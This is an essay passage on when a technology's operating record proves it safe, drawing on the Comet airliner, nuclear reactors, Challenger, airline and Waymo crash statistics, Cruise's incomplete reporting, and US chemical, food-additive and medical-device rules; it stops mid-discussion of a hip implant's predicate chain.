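On 2 May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. To be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) found that de Havilland had relied on well-established design methods. Because the company knew it was going beyond previous experience, it also tested the cabin at higher pressures than any country required.

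Each flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then let it relax. Repeated loads can slowly crack metal, a process called fatigue, even when no single load is large enough to break it. A part's fatigue life falls steeply as the stress rises. If it falls with the fifth power of stress, a plausible figure for aluminium, raising the pressure in an otherwise identical cabin by 50% reduces the cabin's fatigue life to about an eighth. A crack that would have appeared only after an older airliner had retired could therefore appear in a jet within a few years.

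Until about the middle of 1952, neither de Havilland nor the regulators realised that pressure cabins might need special precautions against fatigue. The company then went back to one of its test sections and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked at the corner of a window, after about 18,000 cycles. De Havilland expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights, so it considered the cabin safe.

In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board, and investigators blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline grounded its Comets while a committee looked for causes. The committee thought fire the most likely one and ordered dozens of changes. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about cabin fatigue. Passenger flights resumed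 on 23 March, and 16 days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then had a steel tank built around the fuselage of a used Comet. Investigators filled the tank and the cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a burst cabin would tear without exploding, and investigators could see where the tear began. This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830, its skin split at the corner of a window. Wreckage from Elba showed fatigue at the corner of a similar opening in the roof.

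The earlier test was misleading because de Havilland had already pressurised the same section to twice its working pressure to prove the cabin's strength. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. Comets in service had never been overloaded this way, so their cabins lacked that added resistance.

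Fatigue also made the fleet's total flying hours a less reliable guide to its future safety. By the time the fleet stopped flying for good, Comets had covered about ten million miles in almost 25,000 hours. If the risk were the same on every flight, engineers could add all the flights together and apply the rule of three. Ten aircraft that had each flown 800 times without a failure would have 8,000 flights between them, which would put the risk below about 1 in 2,700 per flight. But if their cabins tend to crack after about 1,000 flights, most of the aircraft could be lost within the next few hundred flights each.

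Evidence of how an aircraft design ages comes from the oldest aircraft in the fleet. In July 1953 no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. One was later lost near Elba after 1,290 flights, and another near Naples after 900. Commercial success can make a lack of such evidence harder to notice, because a manufacturer with many orders keeps adding new aircraft, which increase the fleet's total hours without showing how the design ages. Even the oldest aircraft is an imperfect guide, since the inquiry expected fatigue life to vary at least ninefold among cabins built to the same drawings.

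In 1956 British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. A redesigned Comet returned to commercial service in 1958. By then, Boeing and other manufacturers were designing jets so that other parts would carry the load if one part cracked.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, cited them as an example of the lock-in that Arthur had described. He argued that light water, which many considered inferior to other technologies, came to dominate largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used the same type of reactor as the submarines.

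The early orders were also weak evidence of what customers thought the technology was worth. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, General Electric offered plants at a fixed price and was prepared to lose a lot of money on them to get ahead in the market. Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek in December 1963. An official history for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, calls the boom that followed the "great bandwagon market".

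Reactors grew in size much faster than anyone gained experience running them. By 1963, American utilities had operated no reactor much larger than 200 megawatts. By 1966, they were ordering plants of more than 1,000 megawatts, three years before Oyster Creek began producing power.

A larger reactor is harder to keep safe after it shuts down, because its fuel goes on producing more heat. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat when running and about 200 megawatts just after shutdown. A 200-megawatt plant would have only about 40 megawatts to remove. Engineers had expected the containment building around a small reactor to hold even if the fuel melted. By the mid-1960s, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission feared that molten fuel from a large reactor could break through the containment. Safety then depended much more on emergency cooling systems that would stop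 the fuel from melting.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor had a capacity of about 900 megawatts and had been in commercial service for only three months. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made much the same mistake. But that reactor was running at 9% of full power, and they corrected the error before it damaged the fuel. The incident was a clear warning, but its lessons didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

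The accident made the NRC pay more attention to severe accidents and human error, and it stationed inspectors permanently at every commercial plant. The industry set up an institute to enforce common standards, as the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* describes. People often overestimate how much the accident did to end the boom. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) lists many scholars who consider developments in the late 1960s and early 1970s more important to the industry's decline.

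Light-water reactors dominate nuclear power, which has a very good safety record. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Her figure includes deaths from Chernobyl, which had a different type of reactor, and Fukushima, which had light-water reactors. At Three Mile Island the containment building held, and researchers have found no clear evidence that the radiation killed anyone. Devanney, a nuclear advocate, says in the essay *Nuclear power not only can and should* that the early American plants have produced some of the cheapest electricity ever without harming any member of the public.

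Lock-in therefore doesn't show that a technology is dangerous. Cowan argued that a better reactor might have lost out to the one that was adopted, but the adopted one could still be much safer than burning coal. The good record also doesn't show that enlarging reactors so quickly was prudent at the time, because engineers and regulators changed the plants and how people ran them as they discovered new problems. It is uncertain how much credit each change deserves. A LessWrong *Book Review* of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?* questions whether formal risk assessment deserves as much as the book gives it, since operators were also gaining experience and the technology was maturing.

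### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger was lost because engineers and managers had come to accept a warning as normal. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but hot gas had eroded or leaked past them in several boosters that came back from successful flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described how officials reasoned about this damage. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam of a new bridge. Even if the bridge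 hasn't collapsed, the beam was never supposed to crack, so the crack shows that the designers misunderstood something. Nobody knew why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

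The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of 24 successes was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability was almost 100%. The successes therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.27, which was little help in choosing between estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

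The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the underlying process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People notice a design behaving in a way it shouldn't, study the problem, and decide that the risk is acceptable. When nothing terrible happens, they come to expect that behavior and judge the next departure against this new standard. In Vaughan's account, engineers as well as managers had approved the earlier flights with damaged seals, and they had mostly followed NASA's procedures. She disagreed with the popular view that reckless managers had broken the rules.

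Feynman found a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Vaughan's idea is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Any complex machine has many small anomalies, and engineers who refused to accept any of them would never launch. With Challenger, though, engineers had a more specific warning from earlier flights. Challenger launched at about 36°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Cold rubber springs back and seals a gap more slowly. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay, but the discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged rings, one of which had launched in warm weather.

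The commission later looked at all 24 flights. The rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Comparing the temperatures of flights with and without damage revealed a pattern that merely counting the undamaged flights as successes had hidden.

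### When an old record still applies

People deciding whether to enlarge a design need to know whether the same causes will govern its behaviour at the new size. If they are unsure, they can write the risk as

risk = (1 − c) × risk if the causes are the same + c × risk if they have changed

where c is the probability that some new effect has become important. The old record informs only the risk if the causes are the same. As an illustration, imagine that this risk is 1 in 10,000, that the risk would be 1 in 10 if a new effect had taken over, and that c is 5%. The total is then 0.51%. A record ten times as good, putting the risk under the old causes at 1 in 100,000, would lower the total only to 0.50%. An investigation that reduced c from 5% to 1% would lower it to 0.11%.

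An investigation into whether a design can be safely enlarged starts with the quantities that could make it fail, such as a strut's slenderness, a cabin's stress or a seal's temperature. It checks whether any of these would fall outside the range of earlier versions. Size alone can be a poor guide, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge showed. Engineers can then test the affected parts under the new conditions, which Cooper declined to do for the Quebec Bridge.

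This method works only for effects that somebody has thought of. For other effects, the best evidence may be behaviour that the design didn't predict, even when it has done no harm. A swaying deck or an eroded seal shows that the designers don't fully understand their design, so it should raise c. At NASA, however, each safe return made people more comfortable.

Cable-stayed bridges show what can happen when engineers respond to such signs. They were originally designed for spans of up to 1,200 feet. By 2006 some designs exceeded 3,000 feet, and the cables of many bridges had begun to vibrate unexpectedly, often in wind and rain. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, the cables moved as much as four feet from side to side. Engineers tried a damper on one cable, saw that it stayed still while the cables near it swayed, and fitted dampers to the others.

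Petroski accepted that these repairs had controlled the vibrations, but he worried that they were making engineers confident they could fix any new bridge the same way before fully understanding the aerodynamics. He also reported that some engineers thought a profession whose structures never failed would be wasting money on excessive caution.

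## Operating records that became good evidence

The jet airliners that followed the Comet show that years of commercial use can establish that a technology is safe. People know that flying is safe because flights were counted and crashes investigated, not because airlines sold many tickets. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 998 million departures since 1959.

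### Airliners after the Comet

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology. Each rate below is a ten-year average from the latest period in which that generation still flew enough to give a meaningful figure.

| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
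| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits | 0.04 |

At the first generation's rate, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have included about 86 fatal accidents. Airbus counts three, leaving out the crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the year's rate from 0.09 to 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights.

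Other organisations count differently. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), includes propeller aircraft and reports eight fatal accidents in 2025. The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, covers only scheduled flights and reports four, down from ten the year before. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one crash caused most of the deaths in 2025, so a single year's deaths are a poor guide to whether flying is getting safer.

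Longer periods are more informative. IATA's figures show one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The second figure is based on about 31 accidents, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 3.9 million to one in 8.2 million. Even one in 3.9 million is better than the 2012–2016 figure.

Airbus built the jets that made 79% of fourth-generation flights, so it has an interest in crediting new technology. Pilot training, airports and airline management also improved over the same decades. But some of the gains came in the kinds of accident that engineers had set out to prevent. Crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground were 87% less frequent in third-generation jets, which introduced terrain warnings, than in second-generation jets. Crashes after a loss of control were 91% less frequent in the fourth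 generation, whose computers guard against it, than in the third. A general improvement in airline management wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

### How one aircraft's fault protects the others

Airlines and manufacturers must report many faults even when no one has been hurt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), American manufacturers must report certain failures and defects within 24 hours of confirming them. FAA's *AC 21-9B* (2010) lists similar duties for airlines and repair stations, and eCFR's *§ 135.415 Service difficulty reports* requires small charter and commuter operators to report problems such as fires during flight. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and they usually aren't punished for honest ones. These reports reduce the number of failures missing from the record.

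The Chicago Convention, an international treaty, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and often criticises it. This independence matters because a regulator that approved a faulty design has a reason to blame the pilot.

The system has gaps. IATA found that only 63% of the reports due from governments on accidents between 2019 and 2023 had been completed as the treaty requires, and only 19% in Africa. Completing reports doesn't guarantee safety. The former Soviet countries had the highest completion rate, at 81%, but their accident rate in 2025 was more than twice the world average.

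Regulators can order airlines to correct a fault in every aircraft of the same type. In November 2025 the left engine came off a UPS cargo plane, a 34-year-old MD-11, as it took off from Louisville, and 14 people died. Within four days the FAA had barred MD-11s from flying until they passed inspection, and it soon extended the order to the similar DC-10. Investigators later reported fatigue cracks in the parts that had held the engine to the wing. Common-cause failure makes a large fleet dangerous, but because the aircraft are similar, regulators can also use what they learn from one accident to protect the rest.

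Manufacturers also need approval to change a certified design, and for a big enough change they have to apply for a new certificate. These rules are meant to stop them from relying on a record that no longer applies, but they can fail. Boeing gave the 737 MAX, a descendant of a 1960s airliner, software that earlier 737s didn't have, so those planes' decades of safe flights were no evidence about it. The software could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Regulators approved the aircraft without fully understanding the software, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

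### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis have a much shorter record, but researchers have already learned a lot from it. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its researchers calculate the human crash rate from police records and estimates of total mileage, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also adjust the human rate of injury crashes upward, because an estimated 32% of those crashes are not reported to the police.

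The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are based on those counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for error in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
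| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused and count injuries to anyone involved. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% lower than the benchmark, those with cyclists 86% lower and those with motorcyclists 82% lower.

Waymo's researchers had published similar results after peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% below the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's summary of the study gives reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The company has since driven almost four times that distance, and the reductions have hardly changed, whereas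 they would probably have shrunk if the early results had been due to luck.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, describes its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. Some described trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

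Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is a 68% reduction, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% after allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40% less often, which makes sense because careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind.

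Nobody can yet say with confidence whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference, and it doesn't report deaths separately. It has driven 271.3 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet with no deaths would need. But at the national rate for human drivers, that distance would produce only about three deaths. Waymo's cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

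The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since speeding and drunk driving cause many of both. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but a simulation can leave out dangers specific to driverless cars.

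### Objections to the comparison

Some critics say the average human driver is too easy a benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that its taxis share the road with these drivers, so the comparison shows how replacing an average driver affects safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that used a harder benchmark, people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Over 25.3 million Waymo miles, property damage claims were 86% lower than for those drivers and injury claims were 90% lower. This answers the objection about old cars, but nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers.

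Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate with or without the correction for unreported crashes. The correction raises the human rate, and Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate behind it may not fit every city. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, still almost four times Waymo's 0.67. The comparisons for airbags and serious injuries don't use this correction.

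The choice of roads matters more. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because its cars spend more time in the crowded parts of a city. Waymo therefore reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, although its cars had a slightly higher injury-crash rate in San Francisco. IIHS counted all crashes serious enough to report and found 76% fewer in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this gap may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer than they are.

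Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is 66% lower than even the Phoenix benchmark, which is itself much lower than the San Francisco one. The exact size of Waymo's advantage is uncertain because it depends on the benchmark, but a benchmark would have to be wrong by a very large factor to remove that advantage.

Other objections concern how and where the cars drive. A Chinese account of the IIHS study, ifeng's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. It also reports that almost half of Waymo's miles were driven with nobody in the car. This could lower the injury count, since an empty car has no passengers to injure, but Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is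 inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Waymo itself supplies the data, and Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider it incomplete. Outsiders can check the crash count, because Waymo publishes a list of its crashes that anyone can match to the federal reports, but they have to take the mileage largely on trust. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Its results are consistent with those of Kusano and colleagues, who found especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. This agreement makes a mileage error a less plausible explanation for the pattern, although the method can't show how often driverless cars crash.

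### What Cruise left out

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That spring, Cruise had announced that its cars had 54% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human drivers in comparable conditions.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

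Cruise employees met officials the next day and didn't tell them about the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. They also found that nobody had pointed out what the video showed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

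A customer comparing the two services' sales that September would have learned almost nothing about what either company's car would do with a person trapped underneath. Both services had passengers willing to pay, but those passengers could not have known this either. A count of crashes would also have missed the fault, because a human driver had started the accident and it would have counted as one injury crash whether or not the car had moved again. To find the fault, investigators needed an honest description of what happened.

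Once the fault was known, it was fairly easy to correct. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November to change how they behaved after a collision. But outsiders had reason to doubt the rest of Cruise's record, since they couldn't tell what else it had left out of its reports.

Waymo's advantage is that other people can measure its performance. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, including some with a human supervisor in the car, but had no mileage to compare them with. Fifty crashes would have been an excellent record over 50 million miles, but more than twice the human rate over five million. Waymo had 89 such crashes, but researchers know how far its driverless cars drove, and relative to that distance its record looks safe.

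### What turns use into evidence

Use becomes good evidence of safety when people measure exposure, report failures, compare the results with those of a suitable group, keep the design stable enough for the record to apply, and let outsiders check the data. Each condition rules out a different way a dangerous product could look safe, so meeting one very well can't make up for failing to meet another.

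Without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, a growing service may seem to be getting more dangerous when it is getting safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of recorded incidents with self-driving cars was roughly flat over time, while incidents per mile driven in California drifted downward. Neither trend was strong enough to rule out chance, but they illustrate why incident counts can't replace incident rates.

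An operating record needs a consistent definition of failure as well as a duty to report failures. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that occurred with the automation on were serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them. Comparing all 736 with police records would have made driverless cars look far worse than they were. Teoh and colleagues sorted the reports by hand and warn that this will become impractical as fleets grow.

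A comparison group shows whether the number of failures is high or low. Waymo's 183 injury crashes might sound alarming to someone who didn't know that human drivers would have had about 1,000. The comparison group has to face similar conditions, which is why so much of the research deals with whether the roads and the crash reporting are comparable.

Driverless cars do worst on design stability. An airliner may fly for decades with few important changes, whereas Waymo's record combines results from many versions of its software and hardware. The company replies that most of its miles are recent and that it evaluates every new version before release. The combined record is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and checking software has worked so far. It is weaker evidence about next month's version, and weaker still about conditions the cars have seldom met, such as snow, which Waymo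 says is rare in the cities in its data.

Outsiders' access to the data depends largely on Waymo's goodwill. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so a company whose results got worse could stop publishing its mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the study showed that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

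## Laws and standards that accept past use as proof

When a government starts requiring safety tests, thousands of untested products are usually already on sale. Testing them all would be expensive and would take laboratory time away from the most suspicious ones. If basic toxicity tests cost $250,000 per chemical, testing the 62,000 industrial chemicals in American commerce in 1979 would have cost $15.5 billion. Long use also provides some evidence of safety, since people would have noticed by now if flour were a fast-acting poison. Many laws and standards therefore accept a history of use or sale in place of tests, but the amount of evidence they require varies widely.

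| Rule | What counts as past use | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976 | Being on the market | Nobody, since the regulator had to show a risk |
| US food law, 1958 | Wide consumption before 1958 | The company, to its own satisfaction |
| US medical device law, 1976 | Similarity to a device already on sale | The manufacturer, to the regulator |
| EU novel-food law, 2015 | 25 years in the diet of another country, plus data on composition | The applicant, to regulators in every member state |
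| IEC 61508, an engineering standard | Recorded use of the same version in similar conditions | The supplier or user, to a safety assessor |

### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compile an inventory of chemicals in commerce. Denison, in a primer on the law, puts the original inventory at some 62,000 substances. Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but they could go on making anything in the inventory. It didn't matter how long or in what quantity people had used a substance, or whether anyone had looked for harm.

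EPA had to demonstrate certain health or environmental risks before it could order tests on an old chemical, according to *Chemical Regulation*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had obtained complete test data on only six chemicals since the law passed. By 1994 the agency had assessed the risks of about 2% of the chemicals in use, according to GAO. GAO told Congress that by 2006 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%.

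Companies volunteered data on many of the most common chemicals, but EPA still had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict one. In 1989 it banned most uses of asbestos, which scientists had long known to cause cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because EPA hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The law may have favoured more dangerous products, since a safer substitute had to go through a review that the old chemical had not.

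*What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes widespread dissatisfaction with this slow progress, and in June 2016 Congress amended the law. EPA says it must now evaluate existing chemicals under "clear and enforceable deadlines". The amended law requires at least 20 evaluations to be under way at a time, and each may take about three years. At that pace, EPA would need some 9,000 years to get through the original inventory. Many of those chemicals are no longer made, and EPA can set aside the ones that look harmless, but it has struggled even with the first few. In 2023 GAO expected EPA to keep having trouble recruiting the staff it needed to meet its deadlines. The reform is also unsettled. *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, from the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reported in 2026 that committees in both houses of Congress had drafted significant changes to the law but had not introduced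 them.

Since 2007 the European Union has instead made companies supply safety data on old chemicals as well as new ones. Companies had registered more than 20,000 substances by the last main deadline in 2018, though regulators have found gaps in many of the files. Still, this weakens the argument that checking old chemicals would cost too much, at least when the companies that profit from them have to pay.

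### Food that people already ate

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives, but it exempted any substance that qualified experts "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. Experts usually have to base this judgement on scientific evidence of the same quality as an additive needs for approval. If people ate the substance before 1958, though, experience of its use in food is enough. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Part 170—Food Additives*, that experience must include a "substantial history of consumption" by a significant number of consumers. Only consumption before 1958 counts, so a company can't cite later sales.

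This exemption is more sensible than the one for industrial chemicals, because people had at least eaten the substances in quantity and would have noticed if a food made them ill within hours. It would also be unreasonable to require safety data for a food as familiar as vinegar. But the exemption covered manufactured ingredients as well as traditional foods, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed many ingredients as GRAS between 1958 and 1962 without a detailed scientific review. It began checking them systematically in 1969.

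The most harmful mistake was probably accepting partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of artificial trans fat, as safe. Manufacturers liked it because it extended the shelf life of processed food, and they treated it as generally recognized as safe (GRAS) because people had eaten it before 1958. Food Safety News (2015) reports an official estimate that removing it could prevent up to 20,000 heart attacks and 7,000 deaths a year. Americans have roughly 800,000 heart attacks a year, so removing the oil would prevent at most about 2.5% of them, an effect too small for consumers to have noticed. Researchers found the danger through controlled feeding studies and by following large groups of people for years.

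FDA revoked the oils' status in 2015, explaining that past use is no longer sufficient once new evidence ends the experts' consensus (Federal Register, 2015). FDA didn't have to prove that the oils were unsafe at every dose, only that qualified experts no longer agreed they were safe. This is the best feature of the GRAS rule, and EPA had no equivalent. But it works only if somebody does the research, and it worked slowly here. The final compliance date for manufacturers was 1 January 2021 (Food Safety Magazine, 2023), 63 years after the cut-off for common use.

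The same order mentions a smaller mistake from 1989, when FDA affirmed partially hydrogenated menhaden oil, a fish oil, as GRAS because it was chemically and biologically comparable to vegetable oils already in common use. The comparison was probably correct, but the assumption that those vegetable oils were safe turned out to be wrong.

Another weakness is that companies can decide for themselves that an ingredient is GRAS and start selling it without telling FDA. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports that they have been able to do this for nearly 70 years. Some companies notify FDA voluntarily, but if they run into difficult questions, they can ask the agency to stop its evaluation without regulatory consequences. Of the 1,215 notices FDA has resolved, 231 ended this way, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026).

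In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed FDA to explore ending these unannounced sales. On 10 August 2026 his department, HHS, proposed a rule that would make companies notify FDA of their GRAS conclusions. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and companies would have 18 months to comply once a final rule took effect. The proposal wouldn't require approval, and FDA officials repeated in October that qualifying ingredients would stay exempt from approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

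Even under this reform, products with a history of sale would get easier treatment. Traditional foods from before 1958 wouldn't need a notice, and for one year companies could use a shorter form to register other ingredients already on the market. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) advises companies to keep invoices and shipping records, because they would have to prove past sales but wouldn't at first have to submit the safety data. FDA would publish these submissions without endorsing them, and could demand a full notice later. That would be an improvement, since a regulator can't review an ingredient it doesn't know about. But a final rule may not survive in court. FDA wrote in 2016 that it lacked express authority to require such notices, and by August no bill to grant that authority had sponsors from both parties.

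### Medical devices that resemble older ones

A manufacturer can usually sell a moderately risky medical device in the United States after showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. This route is known as 510(k). The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

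The rule depends on resemblance, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show how often the predicate failed or even how many people used it. The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device, and so on back to devices sold before the modern law took effect in May 1976. A device can generally serve as a predicate even after its maker stops selling it, and sometimes even after a voluntary recall.

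Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose each new version of an implant is 3% larger than its predicate, a difference a reviewer might reasonably accept. After 20 versions, the implant is 81% larger than the original, and nobody has compared the two.

FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turned inside a metal cup, without a clinical trial, and it went on sale in the United States in 2005. In a 2013 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predicates, and their predicates, through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy had compared the ASR with other recent metal-on-metal hips, whose makers had compared them with earlier implants, and so on back to designs from before 1976 such as the McKee-Farrar and the Ring. Surgeons had largely abandoned those early hips in favour of metal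 balls in plastic sockets.

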